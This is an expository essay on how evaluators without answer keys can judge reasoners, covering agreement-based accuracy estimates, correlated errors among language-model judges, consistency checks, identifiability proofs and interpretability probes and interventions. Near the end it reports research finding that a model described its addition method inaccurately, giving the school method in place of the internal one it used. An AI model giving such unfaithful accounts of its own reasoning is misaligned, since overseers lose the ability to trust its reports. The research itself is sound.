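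*The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau performance index* describes a test in which 58 professionals from four professions and 148 students on an introductory ergonomics course read job descriptions and judged how likely the staff were to complain of arm and hand problems. The professional ergonomists scored higher than every other group. *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, by Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, describes a similar test in which qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the danger of flying in various weather conditions. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference.

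The ergonomists' result supports the index only if we already believe they judge these risks better than the others. The pilots' result could mean that the index misses their expertise, or that flying doesn't teach people to rate written descriptions of weather. To decide, someone would have to compare the ratings with what happened.

A low consistency score is more informative than a high one, because a doctor who rates the same patient 10 and then 30 can't have been right both times. The evaluator should disguise the repeated cases, since a doctor who remembers the first rating can give it again.

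### Working out accuracy from agreement

With several judges, a novice can sometimes measure accuracy as well as consistency. If the judges make independent errors, the novice can infer how accurate they are from how often they agree, without knowing any of the right answers.

Suppose judges 1 and 2 answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

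$$a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Let $x = 2p - 1$, which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Substituting $p = (1+x)/2$ gives

$$a_{12} = \frac{(1+x_1)(1+x_2) + (1-x_1)(1-x_2)}{4} = \frac{1+x_1x_2}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2a_{12} - 1 = x_1x_2.$$

Two judges aren't enough, because this is one equation with two unknowns. If they agree 74% of the time, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, or both could be about 85%. A third judge gives three equations with three unknowns, and we can solve for each judge in turn:

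$$x_1^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}.$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then $x_1^2$ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so $x_1$ is 0.8 or −0.8. Taking the positive value gives $x_2$ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and $x_3$ = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. The judges' accuracies are therefore 90%, 80% and 70%.

The negative value gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which would produce the same agreement, since judges who are usually wrong also tend to agree. To rule these out, the novice has to assume that each judge does better than chance. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, need only assume this of more than half the judges. They also allow for judges who are better at recognising a true "yes" than a true "no", as a doctor might be better at spotting illness than at ruling it out.

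Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already tackled this problem for patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. Their method also handles questions with more than two answers. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each judge's error rates as if those answers were correct. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the judges who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. With the accuracies above, if judges 2 and 3 say "yes" and judge 1 says "no", the evidence is almost balanced. The two weaker judges favour "yes" by (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3), or 9.3 to 1, and the best judge favours "no" by 9 to 1.

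Small samples can badly distort these estimates. If judges 2 and 3 happened to agree on only 57 of 100 questions instead of 62, the formula would put judge 1's accuracy at 102%, which is impossible. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* reports that the classical version of Dawid and Skene's method often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in their original paper, and that such values are rarely plausible.

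With enough data, the approach can work well. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), Platanios, Blum and Mitchell estimated the accuracy of computer programs to within a few percentage points on two real data sets. But *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects to applying their equations to independent judges, because the solution can contain an irrational square root, while the share of questions a judge gets right is always a ratio of whole numbers. This shows that errors in a finite set of questions are rarely exactly independent. Rough estimates are still usable when the errors are close to independent, but can be badly wrong when they are not.

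### When judges share mistakes

If the judges' errors are correlated, the equation needs another term:

$$2a_{12} - 1 = x_1x_2 + 4c_{12},$$

where $c_{12}$ is the covariance of their errors, meaning how much more often both are wrong than we would expect from their separate error rates. A novice who ignores this term will mistake shared errors for accuracy.

Suppose a common misconception leads every judge to the wrong answer on 10% of questions. On the rest, each is independently right 80% of the time. Each judge's true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, but any two of them agree 71.2% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of about 83%. Adding more judges with the same misconception doesn't correct this overestimate.

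A novice who suspected something odd about those questions still couldn't tell what it was. If the 10% were instead so easy that every judge got them right, true accuracy would be 82%, but the judges' votes would follow exactly the same pattern, provided that "yes" and "no" are right equally often.

This problem arises in practice with language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because models that gave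 the right answer to a wrongly marked question would be counted as sharing an error.

More recent models follow the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using the equation, a novice who knew only how often the models agreed would estimate their accuracy at about 97%, and so think they made less than half as many mistakes as they did. The models' majority vote was right 93% of the time, whereas a majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right 98% of the time.

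A majority vote can be less accurate than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer from 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but someone who doesn't know Colombian law can't tell which one.

How often pairs of models fail together doesn't determine how often they all fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong. A statistical model based on every pair's shared failures predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but Chen also proves that groups can have identical accuracies and pairwise correlations and still differ in how often all their members are wrong.

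Forecasts seem to have the same weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The figure for people comes from earlier research, so part of the difference could be due to the questions, because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction.

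Judges can agree because they share a mistake, and an evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing judges that are likely to fail differently. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models were almost uncorrelated with those of smaller, freely downloadable models (a correlation of 0.07). But the smaller models were much less accurate, and a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models alone. They recommend checking the judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers, which reveals both their accuracy and the mistakes they share, although the evaluator then depends on a track record again.

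### Looking for contradictions

An evaluator with only one reasoner can ask it the same question in different words, or ask questions whose answers logically constrain each other. If two answers can't both be true, at least one is wrong. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) use this principle in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* to estimate accuracy without an answer key. If two categories can't overlap, a program that puts an object in both has made a mistake. Similarly, an evaluator who doesn't know Linda's job can still tell that she can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

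Contradictions limit how accurate a reasoner can be. Suppose a reasoner answers 100 yes-or-no questions and the opposite of each, and contradicts itself on 20 of the 100 pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong and accuracy is at most 90%. Accuracy could be as low as 10%, because both answers in each of the other 80 pairs might be wrong.

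The same approach works for probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain, we already know that 60% and 40% would be better. If it rains, the total squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and if it stays dry, it falls from 0.74 to 0.72. But 60% and 40% could still be terrible forecasts, since someone who gave them every day in a desert would be consistent but would greatly overestimate the chance of rain.

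Passing these tests therefore can't confirm that a reasoner is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from a graduate course in which students gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, difficult science questions, asking each one 50 times. In 77% of cases the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those cases its usual answer was wrong. The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact version of the model, but when Ding repeated part of the test, the model was similarly consistent and no more accurate. Shuffling the answer options showed that some of the consistency came from a preference for options in certain positions.

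Logically related questions can expose errors that rewording misses, because they may require a different method. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will say that 52 − 37 is 25, however the question is worded. But if the same pupil can add, they will say that 25 + 37 is 62, not 52. A teacher who had forgotten how to subtract could still see that something was wrong. The test fails if the pupil has a matching fault in addition.

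A reasoner can contradict itself without reasoning poorly. Someone may take two wordings of a question to mean slightly different things, and a child who hears a question twice may take the repetition as a hint that the first answer was wrong. Looking for contradictions also takes time, and checking all 4,950 pairs in a set of 100 answers might take longer than answering the questions did. A reasoner that leaves a few contradictions among trivial answers may be using its time well, so the evaluator should count contradictions separately for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

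## What can behaviour not settle, and what does looking inside add?

A reasoner that never contradicts itself may still go wrong on the next question. Asking more questions helps only if the answers could in principle single out one explanation of its behaviour, a property called identifiability. Edward Moore, John Anderson, and Stuart Armstrong with Sören Mindermann each proved that identifiability fails under certain assumptions, which an evaluator can sometimes reject.

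### A machine that might be counting

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Moore imagined a machine with buttons and lights. It is always in one of a finite number of internal states. The current state and the next button pressed determine the new state, and the new state determines which light comes on. An experimenter can press buttons and watch the lights but can't open the case.

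Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine among all possible machines. Suppose we press a button 100 times and see a green light every time. The machine may always show green, or it may be counting the presses and about to show red on the 101st. Another thousand green lights wouldn't prove that it always shows green, because a machine with more states could count further.

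A known limit on the number of states changes this. If a machine has at most ten states and pressing the same button ten times gives green each time, that button will keep giving green for as long as it is the only one pressed. Counting the starting state, the ten presses take the machine through a sequence of eleven states, so at least one must occur twice. After that, pressing the same button can only repeat the steps that followed the first occurrence, all of which gave green.

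With several buttons, the order of the presses matters too. If two machines have at most $n$ states each and ever behave differently, some sequence of at most $2n-1$ presses will show the difference. To see why, put the states of both machines together and group those that give the same lights after any one press, then after any two presses, and so on. Allowing one more press either splits a group or changes nothing, and once it changes nothing, allowing more presses won't split any groups either. Since $2n$ states can form at most $2n$ groups, the splitting ends within $2n-1$ presses.

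An experimenter who can restart the machine can therefore learn exactly how it will always behave by trying every sequence of that length. With $m$ buttons there are

$$m^{\,2n-1}$$

of them. For two buttons, that is 32 sequences if the machine has three states and 524,288 if it has ten. Without restarts, one press might shut off part of the machine for good, so the experimenter also has to assume that it can get from any state to any other.

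This bound is of no practical use for all but the smallest reasoners. A machine with 64 bits of memory, enough to store eight typed characters, can have 2<sup>64</sup> states. At a million presses a second, an evaluator would need nearly 600,000 years to rule out that the machine was counting towards a red light. People and language models have far more memory. An evaluator who wants only a success rate over a stated range of questions can still estimate it from a random sample, but must assume that the reasoner isn't keeping count of the questions.

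Even an experimenter who could finish all the tests would not know how the machine worked, because machines that work differently can show the same lights for every sequence.

### Two ways to turn a letter

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how people store mental images. Some thought the images are stored in a form much like a picture. Others thought they are stored as propositions, which are abstract statements in the same format as verbal information. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no one could tell from behaviour which view was right.

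One of his examples is an experiment in which Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People generally took longer the further the letter was from upright. On a picture theory, they might store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotate it in small steps. On a propositional theory, they might store a list of its lines, lengths and angles, including its tilt, and change the tilt in equally small steps. If a step takes the same time in both theories, they predict the same answers and response times.

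Anderson proved that such mimicry is possible in general. Let $E$ turn what a person sees into a picture, let $T$ transform the picture, and let $D$ turn the result into a response. If $f$ translates pictures into propositions and $f^{-1}$ translates them back, the rival theory can use

$$E^* = fE, \qquad T^* = f\,T f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D f^{-1}.$$

The translations then cancel:

$$D^*T^*E^* = D f^{-1} f\, T f^{-1} f E = D\,T E.$$

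Both theories give the same response to everything the person sees, and their intermediate steps match one for one.

The proof requires a translation that a computer could carry out in both directions without losing any distinctions. Matching the response times also requires assuming that the rival system works fast enough to make up for the time spent translating back and forth. Anderson thought this assumption was acceptable because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule it out. He added that the rival theory can usually do something simpler than translate, such as changing the number that represents the tilt.

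Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that a theory has to explain behaviour as well as reproduce it. If a theorist sets the speed of each step by copying a rival theory's predictions, the resulting theory doesn't explain why a larger tilt should take longer.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that the theorem supported Anderson's conclusion. He alleged several fallacies, including the belief that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. Suppose one theory holds that people store a picture of a table, and another holds that they store only the statement that the cup is to the left of the plate. Nobody could rebuild the picture from the statement. Only someone with the picture could say whether the gap between the cup and the plate was wider than the cup, so an experimenter could tell the theories apart by asking.

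Anderson could answer that a longer list of propositions would include the distances. His result holds for the broad choice between pictures and propositions, where theorists on either side can add details and adjust speeds. But he says researchers can test and refute a theory whose details were fixed in advance, and that this would also refute every equivalent theory. He thought parsimony and efficiency might show whether people use one code or two, but that only decisive physiological data could show whether a code was pictorial.

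Unknown speeds also make it hard to judge how well a reasoner manages its resources. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, describes a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, then asked whether a given digit had been on it. People took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference. They seemed to search the whole list even after finding the digit. Buller concludes that the brain is somewhat inefficient, and that we shouldn't prefer a theory just because it describes a more efficient procedure.

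His warning about simple theories is sensible, but searching the whole list may not be wasteful. Suppose scanning a digit takes 40 milliseconds, checking whether there has been a match takes 100, and the digit is equally likely to be in any of six places. Scanning all six and checking once takes 340 milliseconds. Checking after every digit and stopping at a match takes an average of 490 milliseconds (3.5 × 140). If a check takes only 10 milliseconds, the times are 250 and 175 milliseconds, so stopping early is faster. As with the demands of attention, an evaluator has to know how long each operation takes before calling a search of the whole list a fault.

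### One losing move

Evaluators also have to know what a reasoner is trying to do. Suppose a chess player has three legal moves, one that wins, one that draws and one that loses, and he plays the losing move.

| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Poor player | To win | Picks the worst move for his goal |
| Good player | To lose | Picks the best move for his goal |
| Indifferent player | Nothing | Plays this move whatever he wants |

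All three explanations predict the move perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the same ambiguity affects all behaviour. They describe a reasoner's goals by a reward function, $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation. A planner, $p$, turns those goals into a policy, $\pi$, so an explanation fits if

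$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Any policy is compatible with any goals under some planner, because a planner can ignore the goals and always produce that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the evaluator already knows what the reasoner would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour can't help.

A scientist would normally respond by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't justify the inference. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

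1. Any explanation that fits is enough to work out the policy, with only a little extra code.
2. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
3. The explanation that the reasoner wants nothing and simply follows this policy takes little more code than the policy.
4. So this empty explanation is about as simple as any that fits.

The same reasoning applies to the explanation that the reasoner wants to do exactly what it does, and always does what it wants. Simplicity can't even tell an explanation from its opposite. If we define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then

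$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A programmer can turn a poor player who wants to win into a good player who wants to lose by adding two minus signs.

These proofs assume a programming language in which such changes take little code. Somebody could design a language that expresses one explanation in a single character, but they would first have to choose which explanation to favour. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify all the particular ways people go wrong. Considering running time as well as code length doesn't remove the problem.

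We can choose between the two explanations if we assume something about the player's goals or skill. If we assume he wants to win, the move was a mistake, and if we assume he picks the best move for his goal, he wants to lose. A $1,000 prize for winning would support the first assumption, but only if we also assume he likes money.

A weaker assumption about skill becomes useful over many moves. Suppose people are never more likely to choose an option because it is worse for their goals. Someone who wants to win but understands nothing about chess should then pick the losing move at most a third of the time. The chance of picking it in ten similar positions in a row is at most (1/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 59,000. A player who does this probably knows which moves lose. Examiners make the same assumption when they take a memory score far below chance as evidence of faking. The assumption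 fails for a chess player who has learned the rules backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which goals are likely. The two argue that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about what others want and how irrational others are, so they must already share some of the assumptions.

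### If two reasoners would always behave alike

Daniel Dennett held that some of these questions have no further answer. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) and *Real Patterns* (1991), he defended interpretivism, the view that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Someone who assumes that a chess program wants to protect its queen can often predict its next move without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett took this success as evidence of a real pattern in the program's behaviour. He accepted that two interpretations might predict equally well, in which case no deeper fact would make one of them correct.

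If competence is a pattern of this kind, two reasoners that would behave alike in every possible situation have the same competence. Block thought the inner process matters even then, so he denied that the machine with a stored reply to everything was intelligent.

Dennett and Block can agree that a record of actual behaviour, such as Ada's exam paper, is only partial evidence. But Dennett thinks that complete agreement in possible behaviour would leave nothing to settle, and Block doesn't. They disagree because Dennett asks only for an interpretation that predicts everything a reasoner would do, while Block also wants to know what produces the behaviour.

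Buller discusses an example that makes the choice between prediction and explanation clearer. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when we type in those numbers, and someone who stopped there would think that it copies its input. But it returns 126 for 6 and 727 for 7, which fits the formula

$$(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5) + n.$$

The programmer then says that the last step is really to add $2n - n$. Owen Flanagan accepted both formulas as explanations, since they always give the same result. Buller objects that they describe different intermediate steps, so they can't both be true of the computer. He calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also correspond one to one. The two formulas are only weakly equivalent. Anderson's mimicking theories have matching steps, so they are strongly equivalent.

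When we judge resource management, we have a practical reason to care about the extra steps. If doubling $n$ and subtracting $n$ takes time or energy, the second program wastes resources, even though it gives the same answers. Dennett could reply that we can measure time and energy from outside, so they are part of the behaviour. He and Block would still disagree about two programs that work differently but use the same time and energy.

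Someone who agrees with Dennett still has a reason to look inside, because nobody observes all of a reasoner's possible behaviour, and its inner workings can be evidence about the behaviour that hasn't been observed. For example, an experimenter who opened Moore's machine and found a counter set to 101 would know about the red light without pressing the button.

### Reading what is inside

Inspection might also reveal goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has to call or fold against Bob. She has strong cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She would call if she wanted his money and judged from her cards that she would probably win. She would also call if she wanted to seduce him by letting him win and judged from his confidence that he had the better hand.

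Reading her procedure could settle the matter. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when the chance is below half, she seems to want him to win. This works only if the quantity we are reading is an estimate of her chance of winning. We can't rely on labels to establish that, because a programmer's label may be misleading and a brain has no labels.

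Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old computer chip running three video games. They could record every transistor and switch off any one of them. Engineers had designed the chip, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against how it actually worked.

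The methods found plenty of structure but did not reveal how the chip processed information. For example, switching off certain transistors stopped one game and left the others running. The transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add numbers, and one game may need an operation that another doesn't. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the result that a transistor of this kind was specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

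Researchers can also look inside a machine for traces of an answer. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) did this with a small language model that passes its internal state through the same block of processing several times before answering. The model learned to follow chains of relations in an invented world, as in the three-step question "Who is the teacher of the neighbour of Ann's mother?" Lam-Muir knew every right answer because he had generated the world.

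One version of the model, trained on questions in English-like sentences, needed 13,055 rounds of training to master three-step questions. During that time it never got more than 3 of 40 four-step test questions right, and by the end it got none right. It then mastered four-step questions in eight rounds. Lam-Muir says the behaviour doesn't show whether the long training built something that the model reused, or whether the model already had the four-step ability but hadn't shown it.

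He also trained a probe, a simple program that tries to predict the answer from the model's internal state. He used it on questions the model had not yet answered correctly, reading the state just before the answer would appear. The probe was right 5.6% of the time. Guessing evenly among the 40 possible answers would be right 2.5% of the time, and the probe did no better than that on an untrained model.

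Most of this advantage over chance could come from some answers being more common than others, since a baseline that used only answer frequencies scored 4.8%. The evidence was stronger in another version of the model, trained on the same kind of questions in abstract symbols. There the probe scored 10.2%, compared with 4.6% for both the frequency baseline and an untrained model. These results are weak and come from one kind of small model, but they suggest that information about an answer can be present before the model gives it.

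Lam-Muir concludes that neither the behaviour nor the probe identifies the computation the model learned. A probe can pick up information the model never uses.

He also could not track how the traces developed during training. The probe used only questions the model hadn't yet got right, so questions dropped out as the model learned them, and no question remained eligible throughout the stage he wanted to study. Any change in the probe's accuracy might have come from the change in questions, so he didn't report a trend.

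### Changing what is inside

Researchers can test whether a reasoner uses a trace by altering the trace and seeing what happens. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

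Lindsey and colleagues found patterns of internal activity associated with Texas, but the model might not have been using them. To test this, they suppressed those patterns and inserted ones associated with California. If the model relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, it should still have said Austin. It said Sacramento, so the state represented in its internal activity affected its answer. They also found signs of a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both that route and the one through Texas.

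Their work also tests a model's account of its own thinking. The model correctly added 36 and 59, and when they asked how, it said it had added the units, carried the one and added the tens. But inside the model they found one route that estimated the total and another that worked out its last digit. The model had apparently described the method taught in schools rather than the one it used.

According to Lam-Muir, two other groups have intervened on the internal steps of reasoning. Ye and colleagues (2025) moved internal states between questions to locate intermediate results that a model could reuse. Jin and colleagues (2026) altered models at successive points in training and found that how faithfully the internal steps reflected the reasoning depended on the stage of training. An explanation of a finished model may therefore not apply to an earlier version.

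Interventions can mislead too. Switching off a transistor, for example, made a general-purpose part look specialised. The test with Dallas was more informative because the rival explanations made different predictions in advance about the model's answer. A large change can also push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, where its behaviour may not show how it normally works. Lindsey and colleagues say their method of tracing a model's steps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

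Evaluators could study resource management in the same way. If a model's internal state seems to include an estimate of how many points a question is worth, they could raise that estimate without changing the question. If the model then works longer on it, the estimate probably helps determine how the model divides its effort.
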